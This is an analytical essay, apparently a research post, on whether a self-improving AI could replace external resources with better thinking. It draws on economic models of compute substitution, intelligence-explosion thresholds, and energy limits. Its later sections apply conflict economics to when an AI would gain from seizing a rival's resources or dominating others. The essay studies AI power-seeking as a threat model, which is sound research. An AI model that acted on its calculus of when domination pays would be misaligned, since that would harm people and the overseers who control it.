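The agent in the second row gets less from each further unit of output, yet its improvement still doubles the value of resources to it. The view that self-improvement can replace power therefore depends on returns diminishing quickly. But improvement can reduce the demand for resources even if the agent's goal isn't satiable in practice. The agent in the last row always prefers more output to less, but after its improvement it would give up only a quarter as much for another unit of resources.

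In these examples γ is constant, but it can also change as an agent improves. Suppose the prover has one conjecture to settle and searches for a proof at random. If one computer has a chance p of finding a proof within the year, a second computer searching independently raises the chance by p(1 − p). When p is 10%, the second computer adds 9 percentage points. When better thinking raises p to 50%, it adds 25, and at 99% it adds only about 1. Even an agent with a satiable goal may therefore want extra resources more as its thinking improves, until it has about a 50% chance of succeeding without them.

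The same γ affects how willing the agent is to gamble. Suppose it has one unit of output and could try to seize resources that would give it four, but would be left with half a unit if it failed. An agent that values output at x should try if the chance of success is above 14%. The threshold rises to 23% for √x, 33% for log x and 57% for −1/x. Agents whose own improvement makes resources less valuable to them therefore also need the best odds before they gamble.

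### When thinking can stand in for resources

Multiplying A by R assumes a particular relation between thinking and resources. It's more general to let output F depend on an amount of thinking T and an amount of resources R, with the condition that doubling both doubles output. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. It is near 0 when they are needed in fixed proportions and well above 1 when either will do. One more unit of thinking then changes the marginal value of resources by

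u′(F) · (F_T · F_R / F) · (1/σ − γ),

where F_T and F_R are the extra output from one more unit of thinking and of resources. Everything outside the last bracket is positive, so better thinking makes resources more valuable if 1/σ is larger than γ, and less valuable if it is smaller.

Better thinking can therefore make resources more valuable to one agent and less valuable to another, even if both have the same goal. Suppose both value output x at √x, so γ is ½. One does particle physics, where thinking can't replace the accelerator, so σ might be ½. Then 1/σ is 2, which is greater than γ, and better thinking makes accelerators more valuable. The other designs bridges and can replace most physical tests with calculation, so σ might be 4. Then 1/σ is ¼, which is less than γ, and better thinking makes test equipment less valuable. If thinking could replace resources perfectly, better thinking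 would make resources less valuable whenever the marginal value of output declined at all.

These values of σ are invented, and the true value for AI research is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test.

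### From coal to computing

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, recounts an argument by the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. He argued that more efficient steam engines made energy from coal cheaper, which led people to use it more widely. Efficiency could then increase the total amount of coal burned. People now call this the Jevons paradox and often apply it to AI.

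Whether greater efficiency increases total coal use depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in the amount bought when the price falls by 1%. If an engineer doubles the work that an engine gets from a tonne of coal, the fuel for each unit of work costs half as much. With an elasticity of 1, people buy twice as much work and burn the same amount of coal. With an elasticity above 1, they burn more. In the simple model above, an agent that buys resources at a fixed price has an elasticity of 1/γ, so Jevons's condition is that γ is below 1.

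Greater efficiency doesn't usually raise total consumption in modern energy markets. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* (early 2025) says that most empirical studies find that demand rises, but too little to cancel the saving. It reports that more efficient water use has often increased total water consumption, while better fuel economy in vehicles has tended to just reduce costs.

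Estimates of the elasticity of demand for computing fall on both sides of 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud-computing service in 2013, later figures between about 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and another of about 0.5. If an algorithm halved the computation needed for every job, customers would use 15% more computing in total at an elasticity of 1.2, but 29% less at 0.5.

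*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate of just above 1 for the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI, which it suggests leaves limited scope for the Jevons paradox. At that level, better algorithms would leave the total amount of computing roughly unchanged. But a short-run estimate misses uses that people invent only after prices have been low for some time. Estimates for a single product can instead be too high, because some of the new customers have merely switched from a rival.

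### Cheaper AI and dearer AI

The price of a given AI capability has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared what it cost to run language models on three sets of test problems between April 2024 and November 2025. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on difficult science questions and about 12 a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5, but it was so uncertain that the cost might not have fallen at all.

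Part of this fall came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, which companies can't easily sell for much more than they cost to operate. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated that algorithms cut the cost by a factor of about 3 a year. This figure depends on looking only at the best-value models. When they included all the downloadable models, they found no clear improvement on the science questions, perhaps because many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed.

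Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls to a tenth, but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much computation, so the best result costs ten times as much. On the science questions, about half of the progress among the best-value models came with higher spending. Developers combined better algorithms with more computation rather than keeping performance fixed and saving money.

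Customers similarly moved to better models as the price of intelligence fell. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report a roughly thousandfold fall in a 2026 article with the same title as the earlier paper. Yet the average price customers paid per unit of text stayed fairly flat because of the move to better models, according to a seminar abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by the amount of text, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage asator quotes in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

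Epoch AI's essay on spending estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of about 3 a year, while spending on computing for AI grew more than a thousandfold over the deep-learning era. It gives two ways better algorithms might have contributed to that growth. They raise the performance a developer can expect from a very large training run, which makes such a run more attractive. They also make AI cheaper relative to alternatives such as human labour, so businesses use more of it.

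This rules out the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending. It doesn't show how much of the rise in spending they caused, because investors might have spent as much or more if the algorithms had improved more slowly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) attributes an explosion of demand to the cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, but demand for AI was already growing fast.

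The longer history of computing suggests that the effect can also reverse. Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, but its share then declined even though computers kept improving. One explanation is that people had most of the devices they wanted, since a second mobile phone adds little to the first. Similarly, the prover's second computer became more useful as the prover's algorithm improved, and then much less so. If AI can do most kinds of human work, Epoch AI expects it to avoid such a decline for a long time, because demand for that work is so large.

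### Why firms are a poor guide to a single agent

Total demand in a market can keep growing as prices fall, even when each customer wants only a little. Suppose a thousand people each want just one train ticket, but some would pay a hundred dollars for it and others only five. As the price falls, the railway sells more tickets and may need more trains. AI markets work partly like this. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that lower prices bring in jobs that were not worth doing with AI before. A single agent with one finite job doesn't have this source of new demand.

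Companies also sell what they produce for money, which buys almost anything, so they rarely have so much that more would be useless. A developer that used a better algorithm to halve its computing bill might lose customers to a rival that used it to build a better model. If the developer buys more chips to avoid this, its purchase is evidence of competition among developers, but is little evidence of what an AI without rivals would want.

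The market provides better evidence about technology than about goals. For example, DeepSeek's main innovations should improve performance even in the largest training runs, according to Epoch AI. Such innovations would give an agent more use for hardware if it wanted the highest possible performance, but an agent with a modest goal could use them to manage with less.

The people who run AI systems also affect how much this distinction matters. A system whose goals require only one computer may still run on a million if the company it works for profits from each one. When better thinking frees computers from one task, an agent with many goals, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, can use them for another, much as a household that saves on heating may spend the money on a flight.

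Better thinking can also raise the value of some outside resources and lower the value of others. Epoch AI argues that if AI could replace workers throughout the economy, businesses would move their spending from wages to computing. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on hardware could rise a hundredfold as a share of the economy. Because the same improvement would make human labour less valuable to an AI and electricity more valuable, the AI would have less reason to make people work for it and more reason to want the power stations that supply their homes.

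## Whether self-improvement can continue on fixed resources

An agent that relies on better thinking instead of more hardware has to keep finding better ways to use the hardware it has. If it runs out of them, it must either accept its current abilities or seek more resources. The best evidence on how soon this would happen comes from economists who have tried to work out what would happen to AI progress if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing.

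A fixed stock of hardware could still support a great deal of research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers and ran at about today's costs, a single leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The question is whether these systems could keep improving themselves without more computers.

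### When progress speeds itself up

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computation it takes to reach a given level of AI performance. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when such gains would lead to *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that speeds itself up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or hardware. This is close to Yudkowsky's question of whether each improvement is enough to produce the next, but in a form that researchers can try to measure.

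Write A for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for how fast it is rising, and C for the capability of AI systems. Past progress affects new progress directly, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier to find, or harder if the easy ones have gone. It also has an effect through AI, because better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

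ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. The second is the effect of capability on new progress, multiplied by the effect of algorithms on capability.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is Ȧ/A. If a 1% rise in A also raises Ȧ by 1%, the growth rate stays the same, and it goes up only if Ȧ rises by more. Suppose a 1% rise in A directly raises Ȧ by 0.4% and also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in AI capability raises Ȧ by 0.8%. The total effect is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so growth slows. If AI became useful enough that a 1% gain in capability raised Ȧ by 1.4%, the total would be 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and growth would speed up.

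Self-improvement can continue even if the sum is below 1. The table shows the factor by which algorithmic efficiency would increase if its initial growth rate were 50% a year and the sum stayed constant.

| Sum of the two effects | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 times | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 12 times | 36 times |
| 1 | 148 times | 22,000 times |
| 1.5 | No limit after year 4 | – |

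No real process would follow the last row for long, because the elasticities would change. But the growth in the second row is enough for an agent that needs a twelvefold gain and can wait ten years. Self-improvement can therefore replace external power for a patient agent with a limited goal, even if the improvement never accelerates. An agent with an unlimited goal, or with rivals who keep buying hardware, needs much more.

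### How strong the loop is now

Nobody has measured these elasticities directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **The return to research**, or how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. They put this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of capability on research effort**, for which they have almost no direct evidence.
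- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation.

The missing factor then has to be at least 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

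The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research.

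They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period when AI went from doing little research to doing a lot, so the latest points were probably worth more than the earliest. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The conclusion also depends on the return to research, which is uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that range from 1.2 to 1.9 for different kinds of AI research. With a return of 1.9, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, so 9% would be enough. If AI did all the research, a return above 1 would be enough by itself, because better algorithms would then increase the number of researchers in proportion. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become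 ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress.

An agent whose inward loop falls short could make up the difference with hardware. In an extended version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI earns money, which buys chips and data, which make AI more capable again. These economic loops add to the total that has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. On the figures above, the inward loop contributes about 0.56 (9% × 6.5, before rounding), so the economic loops would have to add more than 0.44. An agent in this position would have a strong reason to acquire hardware, because it would turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. It could get the hardware by trade, so this is a reason to seek external power but not necessarily domination.

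### Why cheaper AI and abler AI are both needed

Measuring research effort as a single number assumes that enough beginners can equal an expert. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this is implausible for AI research and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computation. The model holds the numbers of human researchers and computers fixed.

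Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI could do only half the tasks and people had to do the rest, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output no more than about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370-fold.

If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same computers have to cover more work, so each task gets less computation. Total research can't exceed what the people and computers can supply together, and neither is growing.

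An explosion, by which Tadepalli means self-sustaining acceleration on fixed resources, therefore requires both efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks impose to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. He calls the number of doublings per doubling of research effort the *returns*, so the returns for each must be above 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
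|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly staff growth at leading AI companies (about 2.4-fold). For the capability returns, he uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

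This last step assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. If length poorly predicts which research tasks AI can do, the high capability returns could be misleading.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli says the simulations only show how far the published evidence leaves the matter open, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency has the lower return, as it did in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none with the slowest fifth.

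These results are compatible with the finding that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has helped researchers so far, while Tadepalli's condition concerns whether the loop could become self-sustaining in the long run, as AI takes over more of the tasks.

His model also leaves out the computers that a real developer needs to train new models and test ideas, and includes only those that run AI researchers. An AI that met both of Tadepalli's conditions could still run short of computers for training or testing.

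### Whether thought can replace experiments

A researcher with few computers can plan experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models and drop the bad ones early. If this works well enough, more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computers. But if an idea's value shows only in a large test, extra researchers will mostly wait for computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. They reasoned that when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with computers will buy much more computing per employee than one that needs the two in fixed proportions.

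The estimate of σ was 2.58 with one model and −0.10 with the other. The first means that labour and computing replace each other easily. In theory σ can't be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two don't replace each other at all.

A made-up example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose wages double while the price of computation falls to a tenth, so that labour becomes 20 times as expensive relative to computation. Suppose companies respond by using 400 times as much computation per researcher. Since 400 is 20², σ is 2, and labour and computation look like good substitutes.

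But suppose the largest models also take 400 times as much computation to train, and useful experiments have to be nearly as large. Each researcher then runs the same number of experiments as before. An experiment now costs 40 times as much (400 times the computation at a tenth of the price), while wages have only doubled. Experiments have become 20 times as expensive relative to labour, yet companies haven't replaced any of them with extra researchers, so σ measured this way is 0.

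If σ is above 1, extra thinking can keep increasing an AI's research effort on fixed hardware, and an explosion is possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then explode only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which they find implausible.

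The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess several of the figures. They assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, so the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs in their second model, is assumed rather than measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed.

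More than a year later, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on computing as mixed. They agreed that an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but said that nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. A self-improving AI might therefore keep improving on fixed computing by learning to get more from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could test this by randomly giving some teams more computing and others more labour, or at least by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

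Research also needs time and data. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, however quickly its designers think, although developers can improve a trained model without starting again. They also expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. This would suit the theorem prover, which can generate and check proofs on its own machines. An AI trying to get better at medicine would need access to patients and might have to wait for the results of trials on them.

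### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

One well-known estimate is that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. An agent that could make similar gains on fixed hardware might not need more computers. But the estimate comes from models that were also getting larger, and much of the gain may have depended on that growth.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Individually, most of the innovations saved less than half the computation. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains, because the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, such as better training data, the total gain for small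 models was less than 100-fold.

The rest of the gain seems to have come from two changes whose benefits grew with scale. The larger was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to about 350-fold for early transformers at the scale of 2023 models. The other change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain that the researchers can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

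An agent limited to a small computer since 2012 would therefore have gained far less from the same discoveries. It might also have missed the most important one, because an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the one it should replace. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing would make such gains harder to discover and to use.

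They add that the apparent rate of progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. If a series of ever larger transformers all use the same efficient modern design, their advantage over LSTMs of the same size grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. The growth comes entirely from using more computers, not from new discoveries. An agent that mistook it for improvement in its own thinking would wrongly expect it to continue after its supply of computers stopped growing.

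The same finding weakens the case for Tadepalli's efficiency returns. One of the four estimates he averages uses only the part of the gain that did not depend on scale, which was about 2.6-fold over eleven years. Used alone, it would put the returns at about 0.1 instead of 1.07. He gives it a weight of one-sixth because it measures training efficiency, while his model requires the efficiency of running a trained model. His main estimate, based on falling prices for using AI, fits his model better. But some of the AI models behind those prices may also owe their efficiency to algorithms that developers could find and train only with large computers.

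These results come from models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. The experiments also cover innovations only up to 2023, which excludes the later methods that train models to reason at length.

There is also a reason to expect better results from an agent that knew its hardware was fixed. Cunningham and colleagues first describe an extreme case in which capability is

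C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is the amount of training computation. With T stuck at 100, capability can't exceed 10,000 however good the algorithms become. But they point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they were buying large computers. They had little reason to look for algorithms that did more with small ones. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have every reason to look, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent.

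So the record may understate what self-improvement can achieve when it is the only option. The record also can't show that good algorithms for small computers exist, and the prover could benefit from a shortcut only because one existed.

### What AI has sped up so far

AI systems have already made large gains on tasks where the hardware stays the same. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a piece of code for training an AI model. The best speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. AI research as a whole has evidently not sped up that much, since such a large change would be obvious without an economic model.

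Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its overall rate of progress. That may have changed, since METR later estimated, with uncertainty, that the rate had doubled. Even a doubling is far below 52-fold.

A large gain on one task can produce only a small gain overall. Suppose a job has two steps that take equal time, and AI makes one of them 52 times as fast. The other step still takes as long as before, so the whole job gets done only 1.96 times as fast. Even if the faster step took no time at all, the job would get done only twice as fast. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts, each ending when the parts that AI can't yet improve take up most of the time.

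The task itself can also leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Code that starts far from its best possible version can improve a great deal once, but may never improve that much again.

In an experiment by METR, AI agents looked for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some improvements cheaply, but almost stopped finding new ones once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. This suggests that when present agents run out of ideas, more computing time doesn't give them many new ones, though the result for agents comes from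 a single run and later models may do better.

AI may also improve most at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. It would be enough for the theorem prover, but an agent that wanted to run a country, or even a hospital, would also need skills it can't practise on its own hardware.

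### How much thinking a joule can buy

Even a perfect program needs energy, and physics limits how much computation a joule of energy can support. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that draws 1,000 watts can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second, however good its design.

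Present chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's B200, a chip for training and running AI models, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 150 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

But an operation on two numbers involves much more than erasing one bit. If a conventional circuit needs 1,000 erasures, the gap shrinks to about 150,000. The circuit also has to use about 50 times the minimum energy for each bit if random heat is to flip a bit only once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which leaves a gap of about 3,000. Moving data along wires takes energy too, often more than the arithmetic. Chips could therefore become millions of times more efficient, or perhaps only hundreds, depending on what one counts as unavoidable.

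People who doubt that an AI could improve itself enormously on fixed hardware emphasise these practical constraints. They argue that the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is already close to the best that physics allows for a reliable machine of its kind. They also think that any efficient learner has to look roughly like a neural network, so rewriting the code won't produce a radically more efficient design. On this view, an AI might become 10 or 100 times better on the hardware it has, but not a million times better. It could make up for inefficiency for a while by using more power, but an AI more intelligent than all of humanity would need a great deal of energy.

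The opposing argument is that Landauer's limit restricts how many operations a computer can perform per joule, not what those operations achieve. The theorem prover can check only so many sequences of moves per joule, but its shortcut reduced the number it had to check by a factor of about a million. No law of physics guarantees or rules out another shortcut. The limit also applies only to erasing information. In principle, a *reversible* computer, which can run each step backwards and so doesn't have to discard intermediate results, could use less energy per operation. Such a computer would have to work slowly to save the most energy, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

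The experiments on small language models give the doubters some support, since a decade of human effort produced less than a 100-fold gain at that scale, but they are weak evidence about what a much better researcher would find. The doubters' case is stronger for hardware, because an AI that designed a chip 1,000 times as efficient would still be running on its old ones. To make the new chips, it would need time, as well as a factory and materials that it would have to buy, persuade someone to supply, or take.

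## Whether greater ability makes domination cheaper faster than it makes it pointless

Suppose an AI would gain 100 from taking a rival's resources but lose 120 through fighting, damage and lost trade. It would end up 20 worse off, so it leaves the rival alone. Then the AI improves and gets more out of what it already has, so the rival's resources are now worth only 50 to it. But it has also become better at planning and hacking, so it would lose only 12 by taking them. Taking them would now leave it 38 better off, even though it values them less than before.

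So peace depends on how quickly the cost of taking other people's resources falls, as well as how quickly their value does. If the gain had dropped to 10 and the cost only to 60, the AI would lose 50 by attacking and have even less reason to attack than at the start.

The temptation may also be temporary. If a second improvement again halves the gain and cuts the cost to a tenth, the profit is 23.8, and after a third it is about 12.4. An AI that counts harming people as a loss of 20 would attack after the first or second improvement but not after the third. So a mild concern for others could restrain a very capable AI but not a moderately capable one. This assumes the gain keeps falling. For an agent with an open-ended goal, the gain may rise while the cost falls, and then each improvement makes attacking more tempting.

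### When both sides choose between producing and fighting

The figures above leave out the rival's response. Economists who study conflict let each side divide its resources between making things and fighting over what both have made. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources and its rival has 200. Everything they produce goes into a pool, which they share in proportion to the effort each puts into fighting. If side i has Rᵢ units, puts eᵢ of them into fighting and makes aᵢ units of output from each of the others, side 1 receives

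e₁/(e₁ + e₂) · Y, where Y = a₁(R₁ − e₁) + a₂(R₂ − e₂).

More fighting brings a larger share of a smaller pool. Each side does best where the two effects balance, which gives

e₂Y/(e₁ + e₂) = a₁e₁ and e₁Y/(e₁ + e₂) = a₂e₂.

Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging leaves

e₁/e₂ = √(a₂/a₁).

The ratio depends on how productive the two sides are, not on how rich they are. If both make one unit of output from each unit of resources, each puts 75 units into fighting. Each then gets 75 units of the 150-unit pool, although the rival started with twice as much. Poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to fight, a pattern the economist Jack Hirshleifer named in *The Paradox of Power* (1991).

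If the AI becomes four times as productive, each unit of effort it puts into fighting forgoes four times as much output, so it cuts that effort to 50. The rival raises its own to 100, because there is more to take. The AI then gets a third of the pool. Skaperdas (1992) similarly found in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* that, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more its resources are worth in production.

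The result changes if the AI also gets better at fighting. If each unit of its effort counts θ times as much as the rival's, the ratio of the AI's influence to the rival's is

√(θa₂/a₁).

The table shows what each side ends up with after different improvements by the AI.

| What improves | AI's effort | Rival's effort | AI gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Production, 4 times | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
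| Fighting, 4 times | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Both, 4 times | 37.5 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Production, 4 times; fighting, 16 times | 25 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

With these figures, the AI gains the same income from quadrupling its ability to fight as from quadrupling its ability to produce, but the rival's income is four times higher if the AI improves production. An AI that cared only about its own income would have no reason to choose the improvement that is better for everyone else. Improving both abilities equally leaves the shares unchanged, and the AI's share grows only if its fighting improves more than its production. Gans's model has the same weakness, since an AI that robs some people can start robbing everyone when strength takes fewer resources to acquire.

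A gain in production alone gives the AI more reason to want peace. If both sides could keep what they made, the AI would have 100 instead of 75 before its improvement, and 400 instead of 100 afterwards. If instead only its fighting became 16 times as effective, it would get 120 from the contest and prefer that to keeping its own 100. But the productive AI can't bring about peace by fighting less, because the rival makes up the difference, and total effort is 150 both before and after the AI's improvement.

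The formulas hold only while both sides have resources left for production. In the last row, the rival has already put all 200 of its units into fighting. If the AI's production instead became 100 times as efficient, with no gain in fighting, the formula would require the rival to put more than 200 units into fighting. With the rival limited to 200, the AI puts about 45 units into fighting and keeps about 18% of the pool, rather than the 9% the formula gives.

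Running out of resources also explains an exception that Hirshleifer makes. He says the richer side gains relative to the poorer one if conflict is decisive enough, so that a small advantage in effort brings a large advantage in results. This is often modeled by dividing the pool in proportion to each side's effort raised to a power m, or e₁ᵐ and e₂ᵐ. With m = 1, a side that fights twice as hard gets two-thirds, and with m = 3 it gets eight-ninths. If m is 3 and neither side has improved, the AI puts all of its 100 units into fighting, while the rival puts in about 111, takes 58% of the pool and still has resources left for production.

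Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) reviewed this field in *Economics of Conflict* and knew of no attempt to estimate from data how arms turn into victories. The models are therefore better at showing the direction of an improvement's effect than its size. They also assume that everything can be seized, though a rival might find it hard to seize a method that exists only in the AI's memory.

In Skaperdas's model, one side can have power over another while the two cooperate, so domination can exist without fighting. An AI that could easily win a fight might get what it wanted without starting one.

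### When defence makes attack pointless

In the models discussed so far, effort spent on fighting serves equally for attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995) separate offensive weapons from fortifications in *Swords or Plowshares?* and look for conditions in which nobody builds weapons and everyone's property is secure.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. An owner has property worth 100 and builds F units of fortifications before an attacker decides what to do. Each unit of fortification counts as much as β units of weapons. An attacker with G units of weapons takes a share of the property equal to

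G/(G + βF),

and each unit of weapons costs it 1. The first bit of weaponry then gains about 100/(βF) for each unit spent, and further weapons gain less. If βF is at least 100, even the first bit doesn't pay.

If β is 4, the owner needs 25 units of fortifications and keeps the other 75. The attacker builds nothing. But suppose the attacker finds a way to make weapons ten times as effective, so that β falls to 0.4. Complete safety would now take 250 units, more than the property is worth. The owner's best choice is to build 10 units of fortifications. An attacker with 16 units of weapons then takes 80% of the property, and the owner has 10 units left after subtracting the fortifications.

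In this example, the same increase in ability could have made everyone safer if the discovery had made the fortifications ten times as effective instead, because 2.5 units would then have been enough. Whether better thinking leads to domination can depend less on how much an agent improves than on whether the improvement helps defenders more than attackers once others have it too.

### Whether conquest pays when wealth is knowledge

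Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied how much conquerors gained from occupying industrial societies, including the German occupations of the two world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit such societies by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. He attributed Germany's small gains from Belgium in the First World War, and the Allies' small initial gains from occupying the Ruhr in 1923, to a lack of ruthlessness.

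He also argued that modernisation makes conquest more profitable. A richer country has more to take, and cameras and computerised records help an occupier police it. People who don't grow their own food can be starved into working. But he counted only the economic gains from holding territory. He accepted that conquest usually doesn't pay once one includes the costs of winning the territory and of retaliation by other states.

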